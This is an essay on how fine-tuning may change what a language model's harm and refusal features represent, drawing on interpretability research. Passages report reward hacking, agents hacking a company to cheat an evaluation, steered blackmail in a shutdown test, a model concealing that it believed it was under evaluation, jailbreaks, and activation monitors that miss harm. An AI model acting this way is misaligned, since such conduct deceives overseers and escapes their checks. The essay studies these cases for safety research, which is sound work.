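Experiments can show whether fine-tuning changed what activates a feature, what the feature does, or both, and sometimes why training made the change. No experiment measures the feature's content directly, so deciding whether the content changed also requires a theory of content. In the Rewired case, for example, a causal theorist needs to know only what activates the harm feature, while a follower of Millikan also needs to know why training kept the refusals.

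### Harding's three tests

Harding takes three widely accepted ideas about representation and turns each into a test for neural networks. For activations to represent a property, such as whether a request is harmful:

1. they must carry information about the property;
2. the network must use this information to perform a task;
3. it must be possible for them to misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks, which followers of Neander, Millikan or functional-role theory can each adapt.

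A successful probe is enough to show that an activation contains information about a property, such as whether a request is harmful. To show that the network uses this information, a researcher changes the activation so that probes predict the property with less certainty, and checks whether the network's output gets worse. The probes stand in for the later layers. Nobody knows exactly how those layers read the information, so the change must increase the uncertainty of every successful probe that plausibly resembles them. For example, moving a probe's probability that a request is harmful from 0.9 to 0.5 raises its uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Probes for all other properties should predict almost exactly what they did before.

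This last requirement is hard to meet for the harm feature. If removing information about harm also removes information about alarming wording, a drop in refusals doesn't show which of the two the model was using. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that Iterative Null Space Projection, a common method of removing information, can't separate the content a researcher has in mind from confounding content. In practice researchers can train only a sample of the relevant probes, so Harding accepts that the tests show representation to a degree.

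To test for misrepresentation, a researcher changes the activation so that it represents the input correctly. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Similarly, if the harm feature has misrepresented the question about the frozen process, correcting the activation should lead the model to answer.

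But whether the output improves depends on how we score it. In the earlier invented sample, the harm feature was active on 40 harmless requests, and raters wanted the model to refuse 10 of these. Suppose that correcting the activation always makes the model answer. This improves 30 outputs and makes 10 worse by the raters' standard, so the test finds 30 misrepresentations of harm. The test finds 40 if the standard penalizes every refusal of a harmless request. The researcher has to choose the standard before running the test, but the interpretations "harmful" and "raters want a refusal" differ on which standard is correct.

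### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort research on representation into three levels, according to how much a state must do to count as a representation. Applied to the harm feature, they come out as follows:

| Level | What a representation must do | What research at this level can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Carry information | The feature correlates with harm | Which correlated property is the content, and which activations are errors |
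| 2. Usable | Carry information that is relevant to a task, in a format that later layers could read | How the model could use the feature to refuse | Whether the model does so, and which task matters |
| 3. Used | Affect later processing or behaviour | The feature contributes to refusals | The exact content, and uses that the feature may acquire later |

The higher levels handle some cases better and others worse. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual states carry as much information as before. Level 1 provides no reason to call those states mistaken. But Level 3 has trouble with states that don't affect behaviour yet. For example, a person might memorize a foreign phrase by its sound but be able to respond to it only after learning the language.

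The situation is similar for a pretrained harm feature and refusal. Baker and colleagues note that fine-tuning requires only that the original model has the right information in a usable format, regardless of how the model used it. So Level 2 research can identify features that fine-tuning might use, and Level 3 research can check whether it used them.

A causal theory of content needs only Level 1 evidence, plus some way of choosing among the correlated properties. Functional-role theories need Level 3 evidence. Teleosemantic theories mostly need Level 3 evidence and a history of selection. Papers may not provide the evidence that their authors' own idea of representation requires. When Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, some said they thought about representation at one level but published at a lower one, and nobody said the reverse.

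### Comparing what activates the feature

Researchers can apply one probe, unchanged, to both models, as Cao and colleagues did for harm. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did the same for truth in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Using five collections of statements, they built a probe from the difference between a pretrained Llama model's average activations on true and false statements, then tested it on a sixth collection. In the chat version of the model, the pretrained model's probe classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for a probe built from the chat model itself. On each of the six collections, the two probes' scores differed by at most four percentage points.

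If the old probe transfers, a causal theorist can take this as good evidence that the direction has kept its content. It doesn't show what the content is, because a probe that had actually learned to detect alarming wording could transfer just as well. A failure would also be ambiguous. If the old probe fails but a new one succeeds, the information is still there but arranged differently, as it was after the rotation in OLMo-3.

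Researchers can also run the same texts through both models and compare which ones activate the feature most strongly. This test applies under both Neander's theory and causal theories, since both tie content to what the earlier layers respond to. But comparing only the strongest activations can miss a change. Suppose the top 20 texts are the same in both models, and all are requests for bombs, but after fine-tuning the feature is also active, at half strength, on questions about drug doses. The lists match even though this is the Retuned case. Researchers therefore need to compare weak activations too, especially false alarms.

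The result can also depend on which texts are used. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* examined features that seemed "dead" because no text in a large collection had activated them. Prompts based on the words these features promote or suppress activated 62% of those in the residual stream, which carries activations between layers. A comparison of two models on the original collection could therefore miss a change in these features.

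### Comparing what the feature does

Researchers can compare a feature's effects by making the same intervention in both models. Du and colleagues used the pretrained model's truth direction to shift the chat model's answers from "FALSE" to "TRUE" and vice versa. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, this direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 across the six collections, and the chat model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. The chat model's later layers seem to respond to both directions in much the same way.

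Refusal gave a different result. When Du and colleagues added the pretrained model's refusal direction to 100 harmless requests, the pretrained model refused 59% of them and the chat model refused only 8%. The chat model refused all of them when its own direction was added. From this and similar results, they conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from pretrained models to fine-tuned ones.

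One of their results doesn't fit this summary so well. In a version of the model that other developers had fine-tuned only on written examples, adding the pretrained direction made the model refuse 85% of the harmless requests. Removing the direction didn't change how often the model refused harmful requests, which stayed at 99%. The direction could still cause refusals, but the model didn't need it to refuse harmful requests. Only adding the direction would have suggested that its role had survived, while only removing it would have suggested that it had no role.

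These comparisons are most directly relevant to functional-role theories, under which a different effect is a difference in role. Testing for a change in content under consumer-based teleosemantics also requires these comparisons, along with ruling out effects that only steering produces.

### Stitching two models together

A fine-tuned model usually has the same number of layers as the original and the same number of activations in each. Researchers can therefore run a text through the original model up to some layer, and then pass the activations to the fine-tuned model's later layers. This is a form of stitching. If we stitch at the layer where the harm feature occurs, the four simplified cases predict different responses to a harmful request:

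| Case | Original model's activations, fine-tuned later layers | Fine-tuned model's activations, original later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired | Refuses | Doesn't refuse |
| Retuned | Behaves like the original | Behaves like the fine-tuned model |
| New reader | Refuses | Doesn't refuse |
| Disconnected | Doesn't refuse | Refuses |

Stitching at this layer separates changes before the feature from changes after it, but to tell Rewired from New reader, researchers have to look for a second signal further along.

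Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, stitched together 13 pairs of models, each a fine-tuned model and the version it came from. When the fine-tuned models received the earlier version's activations at an intermediate layer, they tended to return to the earlier behaviour, mostly in fluent text. For example, a model that had learned to give bad medical advice gave safe advice again. If fine-tuning had changed only the layers after the stitch, the bad advice should have continued. So the new behaviour must depend at least partly on what the layers before the stitch put into the activations.

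The earlier layers may not contain the whole change. As Sharma and Trivedi point out, the later layers might contribute to the new behaviour without being able to restore it by themselves. Showing that the earlier layers are sufficient requires stitching in the other direction to see whether the original model acquires the behaviour. When Sharma and Trivedi did this, some behaviours switched at similar layers in both directions, while others took many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

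Stitching can also be limited to one token at one layer, as Du and colleagues did while models judged simple factual statements. The pretrained model's activations almost always worked in the fine-tuned model, but the reverse transfer often failed. Fine-tuned models thus seem to keep the old way of representing facts and develop new ways that the original can't use. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found a reverse transfer that worked, on a task that involved tracking entities, such as which object is in which box. The study moved the output of one group of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) from fine-tuned models into the original Llama-7B. This alone raised the original to the fine-tuned models' performance.

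Baker and colleagues class stitching as Level 3 research because it tests whether later layers can use a signal. It therefore suits functional-role theories better than comparing how two models group their inputs. Landau and Keren object that such comparisons can't show why a state has one content and not another, or distinguish correct activations from errors. The objection applies to stitching too. If two models both treat the question about the frozen process as harmful, a stitch between them will work perfectly, and we still won't know whether either is mistaken.

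### Checkpoints as evidence of selection

Etiological theories require evidence about training, which researchers can get from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses six checkpoints of the Pythia models, from step 1,000 to step 143,000 of pretraining, to follow how the models acquire mechanisms for syntax. Its method, which resembles the interchange test, swaps activations between nearly identical sentences. Pythia models of every size trained on the same data in the same order, which makes them easier to compare.

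One could follow the harm feature through fine-tuning in the same way. If training recruited the feature as Dretske describes, we would expect its firing conditions to stay constant and its effect on refusals to grow only once training begins to reward refusals.

The timing alone doesn't prove selection, since the connection might have grown as a side effect of some other change. Researchers who can train the model could go back to a checkpoint and repeat the fine-tuning without rewarding refusals on the requests that activate the feature. If the connection no longer forms, those rewards help explain why it formed the first time. To check whether training also maintains an old use, the researchers could slightly weaken the feature's connection to predictions about crime stories and continue the fine-tuning. If the connection recovers, the old use still has a function on a modern-history theory.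 If it doesn't, the old use may be vestigial, like the emu's wing, or the fine-tuning may have been too short to restore the connection.

### When the measurements disagree

Measurements of the same activations can point to different conclusions. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. For the first three tasks, Chopra compared the copy with the original on 100 test examples after every 400 training examples. One comparison used the raw activations, and another used the features that a sparse autoencoder, trained on the original model, found in those activations.

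After 2,000 examples, the average cosine similarities with the original model were:

| Task | Layer | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Logical inference | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that the stability of the raw activations hides a large change in what they represent. This could well happen if a large component shared by all activations dominates the raw comparison. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. If we subtract the constant 10 from the first coordinate, which carries no information about the input, the similarity is 0. The autoencoder in Chopra's study also subtracts a constant before it extracts features.

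But an autoencoder can also exaggerate a change. This one sets a feature to zero whenever its strength falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a feature that weakens from 1.05 to 0.95 disappears from the list, although the difference may hardly affect the later layers. The autoencoder also learned its features from the original model, so part of the drift could come from a poorer fit to the new activations.

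Both averages cover many features, so the harm feature could stay the same while thousands of others drift. To find out whether its content has changed, a causal theorist would have to look at what makes that feature fire. A functional-role theorist who counts a feature's links to other features as part of its content has more reason to worry about the drift, but would first need to show that the drifting features still affect what later layers do. Chopra tested one small model that had already been through chat training, so the differences may not be the same size in larger models or between a pretrained model and its chat version.

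### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

Researchers who study millions of features can't examine each one in this much detail, so they have another language model write the labels. They usually give this model the texts that activate a feature most strongly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* adds two methods based on the feature's effects. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for each token, and lists the tokens with extreme scores. The other sets the feature to a high value while the model being studied processes ordinary text, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

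The study then compared input-based labels with effect-based labels from the matrix method for 100 features, using only labels that had passed accuracy tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For another 23%, the effect-based label was a more general version of the input-based one, and for the remaining 23% the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature is active mainly on competitive sentences about finance and business and promotes words about war, so it may help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

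Some features are much easier to label by their effect on a model's output than by the inputs that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but whose activating inputs have no simple description. A refusal signal that responds to a mixture of harm, wording and context might be similar.

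In the Rewired case, the input-based label stays the same because the same texts still activate the feature. The effect-based label should change, perhaps from "crime and its consequences" to "refusals". A causal theorist will take the new label as new information about a feature with the same content, while a functional-role theorist may take it as evidence that the content has changed.

An automatic method may miss the change. The matrix method skips the later layers, so if fine-tuning changed those layers but not the matrix, the method would produce the same label as before, even for a feature that now triggers refusals. The method that strengthens the feature does run the later layers, but on short passages of ordinary text, where a chat model may have nothing to refuse. A researcher looking for rewiring should therefore use conversations as well.

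### Is there one fact to find?

Suppose all the tests give clear results that fit the Rewired case. The old probe still works, and the same texts activate the harm feature. Strengthening the feature now produces refusals, as does passing the original model's activations to the new later layers. Checkpoints and repeated training runs show that rewards built the connection. Even if they agree on all these measurements, a causal theorist will conclude that the feature has kept its content, and a functional-role theorist who counts the whole role will conclude that it hasn't.

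Perhaps, then, there is no single fact about content to disagree about. Baker and colleagues lean toward this view. They think that when learning repurposes a representation, as when reading recycles visual cortex, the representation can acquire a new role without being misused. There may be several legitimate answers to what a state is used for. They also think it matters much less which states are *really* representations once we see how many useful notions of representation there are. Whether a system has the structure that a particular notion requires is still a factual question.

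Shea's theory is pluralist in a more specific way, because each content has to explain success at a particular task. As Harding summarizes it, a component represents something if it carries information that helps to explain how the system performs a task, and a behaviour can become a task through selection or learning. If predicting text and refusing requests are separate tasks, the harm feature may need a separate explanation for each. It could then represent "this text is about harming someone" in the explanation of prediction and "this request is harmful" in the explanation of refusal.

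The philosopher Frances Egan goes further in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She holds that a computational theory describes what a mechanism computes in mathematical terms, and that scientists then ascribe contents to its states to show how the computation helps the system do something we care about. On her view, these contents are an explanatory gloss, and no further relation between the state and the world makes one of them correct. An interpretability researcher might label the feature "alarming wording" to explain how the earlier layers work, and "harmful" to explain the model's refusals to the public. Both labels would be acceptable if they served their purposes.

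One objection is that the labels can't both be right about the same activation. When the feature activates on worried parents' questions about overdoses, for instance, the activation is an error if the feature represents harm but correct if it represents what raters want refused. The first reading therefore suggests changing the layers that activate the feature, and the second suggests writing new instructions for the raters.

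A deflationist can answer that the developer's purpose has already settled the matter. If the aim is to help worried parents, their questions should get answers whatever the feature represents, and either repair might achieve this. That is a fair point about the repairs, but people also use misrepresentation to explain why a model failed, and Harding's test shows that such explanations can be false. A researcher's purposes may determine which property and standard of success to test, but they don't determine whether correcting the activation improves the output.

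## What can a feature reveal about a model's goals and values?

Labels also matter because people use them to draw conclusions about what a model wants. Suppose a company says that its chat model values avoiding harm, and supports this by pointing to a feature that detects harmful requests and triggers refusals. The inference from the feature to the value has four steps:

1. The label was right when researchers chose it, so the feature represented harm and not, say, alarming wording.
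2. The label is still right after any later training.
3. The feature works as part of a goal, so the model can pursue the goal by different means and weigh it against other aims. A reflex would produce the same response regardless of the circumstances.
4. The feature also works this way in situations that nobody has tested.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. If each of the four steps had a 0.9 probability of holding given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold would be about 0.66. But a failed step doesn't show that the model lacks the value, since the value might depend on something other than this feature.

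### What each theory lets us conclude

Causal theories help with the first two steps because researchers can check what activates the feature and whether this has changed, though they still have trouble choosing between "harmful" and "alarmingly worded". Causal theories don't help with the third step. A poisoner has to tell poison from sugar as reliably as a pharmacist does, and on a causal theory the same kind of state could represent poison in both, despite their different goals. A harm feature therefore shows what the model can distinguish, but not what the model's goals are.

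A similar gap appears in research on reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend, such as cheating on a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, along with probes that detect it. If the signal represents cheating, these models represent cheating while they are doing it.

On consumer-based theories such as Millikan's, the feature's content depends on what made its use successful, so we can learn something from it about what training rewarded. Training may have rewarded something other than avoiding harm, since raters sometimes want the model to refuse harmless requests. A developer might therefore find evidence of a tendency to please raters, which would look like concern about harm unless the raters were mistaken or absent. Even if the feature has the function of preventing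 harm, the model may not have that goal, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood but doesn't want to pump it. The feature could also fail in untested situations, because things often fail to perform their functions.

Functional-role theories come closest to the third step, because they base content on use, and a model's values presumably consist in how its states affect its choices. But they make the second step harder, because fine-tuning that changes the feature's effects can make its label outdated even if exactly the same requests activate it. The fourth step also becomes part of finding the right label, since a role includes the effects a state would have in other circumstances. A functional-role theorist who knew the feature's whole role would have little left to infer, but no finite set of tests can establish all of it.

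### Contents and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that finding a model's concepts isn't enough to understand it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers identify the complete proposition, they still need to know the model's attitude to it. A model might represent that a war has started because it believes this, has it as a goal, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers wants researchers to identify these propositional attitudes, and eventually to build systems that keep a running record of the most relevant ones, which he calls thought logging.

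The label "harmful" names a concept, but when the feature is active on a particular request, we can perhaps treat it as representing the proposition that the request is harmful. The value of preventing harm has a different content, such as that nobody gets hurt, and involves wanting that to be true. A sadist and a kind person could both believe that a request is harmful. So even a perfect account of the harm feature would describe a belief that might work alongside the value, and researchers would still have to find the value. A separate instruction to refuse isn't the value either, because refusing fulfils that instruction whether or not it prevents harm.

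The value may lie in the model's weights rather than in a feature. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which usually aren't. For example, people believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. He suggests that in a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. A lasting concern about harm would then lie mainly in how the weights make the model respond to the harm feature. A record of activations might show the effects of this concern without containing any state that represents it.

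Chalmers sets a low minimum for having a goal. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he introduces generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. By this standard, a model that refuses whenever the harm feature is active might already have a goal. But we can predict little from such a goal about how the model will behave in other situations. A thermostat that aims at 70 degrees will still turn the heating off in a freezing house if someone holds a lit match under it.

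### Goal or reflex?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) set a higher standard, on which having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have such representations, which they think satisfy the main conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. For the dispositions, they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing a goal is the best explanation of them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

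According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A goal explains this better than a fixed response does, because the agents found an unusual way to achieve it. But the goal was to cheat, so the incident doesn't suggest that any model values avoiding harm.

To learn whether a model has that value, we need situations where refusing and preventing harm come apart. Three simple hypotheses make different predictions:

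| Situation | Reflex to refuse | Goal of preventing harm | Goal of pleasing raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help making a bomb | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A parent asks what to do about a child's overdose | Refuses if the wording activates the feature | Answers | Gives the kind of answer raters preferred |
| Software stops the model from declining | Gives dangerous help | Gives a safer or less useful answer | Gives another answer that raters would like |
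| During an office task, the model finds that the next step will erase a hospital's records | Continues, since nobody made a harmful request | Stops or warns someone | Stops if raters rewarded this kind of caution |

Researchers could run these tests with and without suppressing the harm feature. If suppressing it made the model less careful in the last two situations, the feature would contribute to more than one way of avoiding harm. They could also test whether the model weighs harm against other aims. On the reflex hypothesis, the model refuses whenever the feature exceeds a fixed strength. If the model instead weighs harm against the benefits of answering, the strength needed for a refusal should rise with those benefits.

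Existing experiments reveal only a little about a model's goals and values. In the reply-inversion task, the harm direction can lead to "Certainly" instead of a refusal, which shows some flexibility in how the model uses it, but answering a question about harm doesn't prevent harm. In OLMo-3, refusal depends on much less of the model's moral information than moral judgement does, so the model's refusals are weak evidence of any broader moral values.

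### Similar labels, different effects

Two features can have nearly the same label even though only one affects what the model does in a given case. An informal research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) begins with a harmless example. When a model answers the question "What is the color of grass?", two of its active features seem to be about green, judging by the texts that activate them and the words they promote. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The second feature feeds into features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it does change the model's answer when someone asks for the code for green.

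Anthropic then tested whether such connections help to predict a feature's effects. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

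| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the texts alone, the rankings were only slightly better than chance. Information about later features helped more than that about promoted words, but even the best score was far from perfect.

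The same method bears more directly on goals. In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation, and strengthening one of them led the model to blackmail the person. Strengthening the others didn't, even though one of them had very similar activating texts and promoted words. Anthropic interprets this similar feature as feeding into features about describing a willingness to act, and the one that led to blackmail as feeding into features about acting on it.

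A causal theorist could say that both features represent desperation, but that label alone gives no reason to worry about one more than the other. The downstream connections provide evidence for the third step that the label does not. However, the blackmail occurred only when researchers strengthened the feature. The feature can therefore produce blackmail, but it may play no part in the model's ordinary choices.

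### Whose values?

A chat model's behaviour also depends on its persona, the character it presents in a conversation. This matters for the fourth step, because a feature might support harm avoidance under the usual persona but not under others.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for a compliant persona in two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They instructed each model to be compliant in some prompts and the opposite in others, and took the difference in average activations as the compliant direction. Adding this direction at layer 20 reduced refusals on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. With the direction added, they classed only 42% of Llama's responses as real compliance and 56% as degenerate, which includes incoherent answers and ones that leaked only part of the harmful information.

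The researchers conclude that Llama still computes a refusal but doesn't express it. When they added the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona steering, the model refused only 2.6% of the requests. When they added it after the steering, at layers 22 and 24, it refused 65.5%. Removing the compliant direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 left them at 1.6%.

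Removing the direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but this largely undoes the steering, which was also applied at layer 20. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and this restored refusals to 85.9%. The steering may also have partly cancelled the refusal signal. Zhong and Li rule out direct cancellation because the two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama, with a cosine of −0.18. But they steered at three times a reference length, which pushes against the refusal direction by 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 of that length. We can't tell whether this is negligible without knowing how strong the refusal signal normally is.

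If their conclusion is right, the harm feature and the refusal signal could both work as usual in a model that complies with a harmful request. Any concern about harm would then belong to the character the model usually presents, and we would learn little about its other characters by testing that one.

The question of whether a feature's content changes with its use also arises for persona features. Besides the compliant direction, Zhong and Li extracted directions for four pairs of opposed traits, such as evil and nurturing. The directions in each pair had roughly opposite effects on how hostile and how emotionally attuned the models' answers were. Suppose a pretrained model has a feature for villains' speech in novels, and fine-tuning makes this feature more active when the model writes its own answers. On a causal theory, the feature can still represent villainous speech, which now occurs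 more often in the model's answers.

Before fine-tuning, the feature was no more evidence of bad values than a novelist's ability to write a convincing villain. After fine-tuning, it is much stronger evidence, because it now helps determine how the model treats people in many different conversations. A causal theorist will say that the feature's content is the same and that the new evidence comes entirely from the change in its use. A functional-role theorist may say that the feature's label should change from "a villain is speaking" to something like "speak as a villain".

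### When a monitor's label goes out of date

Developers increasingly want to monitor models through their activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that more of a model's thinking may now happen outside its written reasoning. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

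A monitor of harmful requests could read the harm signal, which reflects detection, or the refusal signal, which reflects use. The two readings can disagree:

| Harm signal | Refusal signal | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model has recognized harm and will refuse |
| High | Low | The model has recognized harm and will comply, or the user only wants it to assess the request |
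| Low | High | The model will refuse a harmless request, or will refuse for another reason |
| Low | Low | The request is harmless, or the model has missed the harm |

A monitor that reads only the harm signal can't show whether the model will refuse. One that reads only the refusal signal misses harmful requests that the model is about to grant, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch. This is a realistic problem. When Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models granted harmful requests, the probe score was still high at the end of the request but typically much lower at the end of the template.

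Reading the refusal signal can also give false reassurance. If a persona in the late layers can prevent the model from expressing a refusal, a monitor that reads earlier layers will predict refusals that never happen.

An out-of-date feature label makes people more likely to misjudge what a model will do. Suppose a company labels a feature "harmful request, triggers refusal" and then fine-tunes the model on programming tasks, which stops the feature from triggering refusal. The same requests still activate the feature, so staff who see the label assume that the model is refusing them. Whichever theory of content the company accepts, it should repeat its steering experiments after each round of fine-tuning, since it can't detect the change from the activating texts alone.

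A high harm signal with a low refusal signal is also useful evidence about a model's values, because the model has recognized the harm and may be about to help anyway. One case doesn't prove that the model is indifferent to harm, since another aim may have outweighed its concern. But if a model regularly helps with requests it recognizes as seriously harmful, and no competing aim explains this, it would be hard to say that it values avoiding harm.

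### Two opposite repairs

When a model fails to refuse, its representation of harm may be damaged, or it may be intact but no longer lead to refusal. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied requests disguised with altered characters. They point out that a damaged representation calls for more or better safety data, while an intact one calls for a repair to how later layers use it. They tried to find out which fault their models had, but couldn't.

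An intervention could help separate the two. Researchers could take a disguised request that a model grants and rerun it with the harm signal from the plain-text version inserted. If the model now refuses, the link from the harm signal to the refusal signal works, and the harm signal was originally missing or too weak. If the model still complies, but refuses when researchers insert the refusal signal, that link is failing.

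This description of the faults assumes that a representation can still exist when it is no longer used. A functional-role theorist who thinks a feature's content depends on its whole role, including its downstream use, would deny this. But they could still distinguish faults that occur before the feature from faults that occur after it, and the repair requires only that distinction.

*HARC* (2026) suggests that both faults occur. It examines jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Successful jailbreaks suppress either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction before the model writes anything, and different kinds of attack suppress them in different patterns. Models also detect harmful content while writing it, even when they failed to detect that the request was harmful. A monitor that reads the harm signal only at the end of the request would miss these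 cases.

The proposed remedy is fine-tuning that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions at tokens in both the prompt and the response. It balanced resistance to attack, general capability and usability better than six other safety methods, and it didn't increase refusals of harmless requests.

Coupling makes refusal follow detection more reliably, but this isn't evidence of a goal, because a reflex could be just as reliable. Coupling might even make the model less flexible. If the two directions always moved together, the model couldn't recognize a harmful request to label it for a safety filter without also moving toward refusal. The finding about harmless requests doesn't settle this, because labelling involves harmful requests that the model should discuss. Coupling could also make the two readings less useful as checks on each other, if an attack that suppressed one signal also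 suppressed the other.

### What does a translation report?

Labels for single features may become less important if researchers can translate whole activation vectors into sentences. Lindsey reports that this is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool of this kind from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards them when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. It doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative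 during training. When they used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

The informational notion of content fits this training best, because a description succeeds by distinguishing one activation vector from others. In the invented sample, someone who guessed that the harm feature was active on exactly the harmful requests would be wrong about 60 of the 1,000, while someone who guessed the alarmingly worded requests would make no mistakes. The goal of rebuilding the vector therefore favours the description "alarmingly worded", even if training preserved the refusals because the requests were harmful.

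The reward doesn't depend directly on what later layers do with the vector. In the Rewired case, the same request produces the same vector at the harm feature's layer before and after fine-tuning, so a translator trained on the original model would describe both the same way. A translator trained on the fine-tuned model might mention refusal, since it starts as a copy of that model. But if the vector could be reconstructed equally well from "the request is harmful" and "the assistant will refuse", both descriptions would get the same reward.

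The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method for reading out a model's concepts, comes closer to measuring downstream use. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number changes when each earlier number changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages Jacobians over many token positions. Rewiring the later layers could change these Jacobians, and so change the concepts the lens reads from the same activations.

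However, averaging can hide how a feature's use depends on context. Suppose the harm feature promotes refusal with a strength of 0.8 in ordinary conversation and 0 when the user asks the model to label a request. If half the positions come from each setting, the average is 0.4, which is wrong for both. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that fits separate Jacobians to different groups of activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It still combines the rest into a single map for each layer, so it can't fully represent a feature whose effect depends on the task.

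A translation may contain words like "believes" and "wants", but these words don't establish that the model has the attitude Chalmers is looking for. The translator, also a language model, can easily write "the assistant wants to avoid harm" where "the assistant has noticed harm" would allow an equally good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings in other ways, including by varying the prompts. Researchers could check a translation about wanting to avoid harm by using the case of the parent asking about an overdose, where a model that wants to prevent harm should answer.
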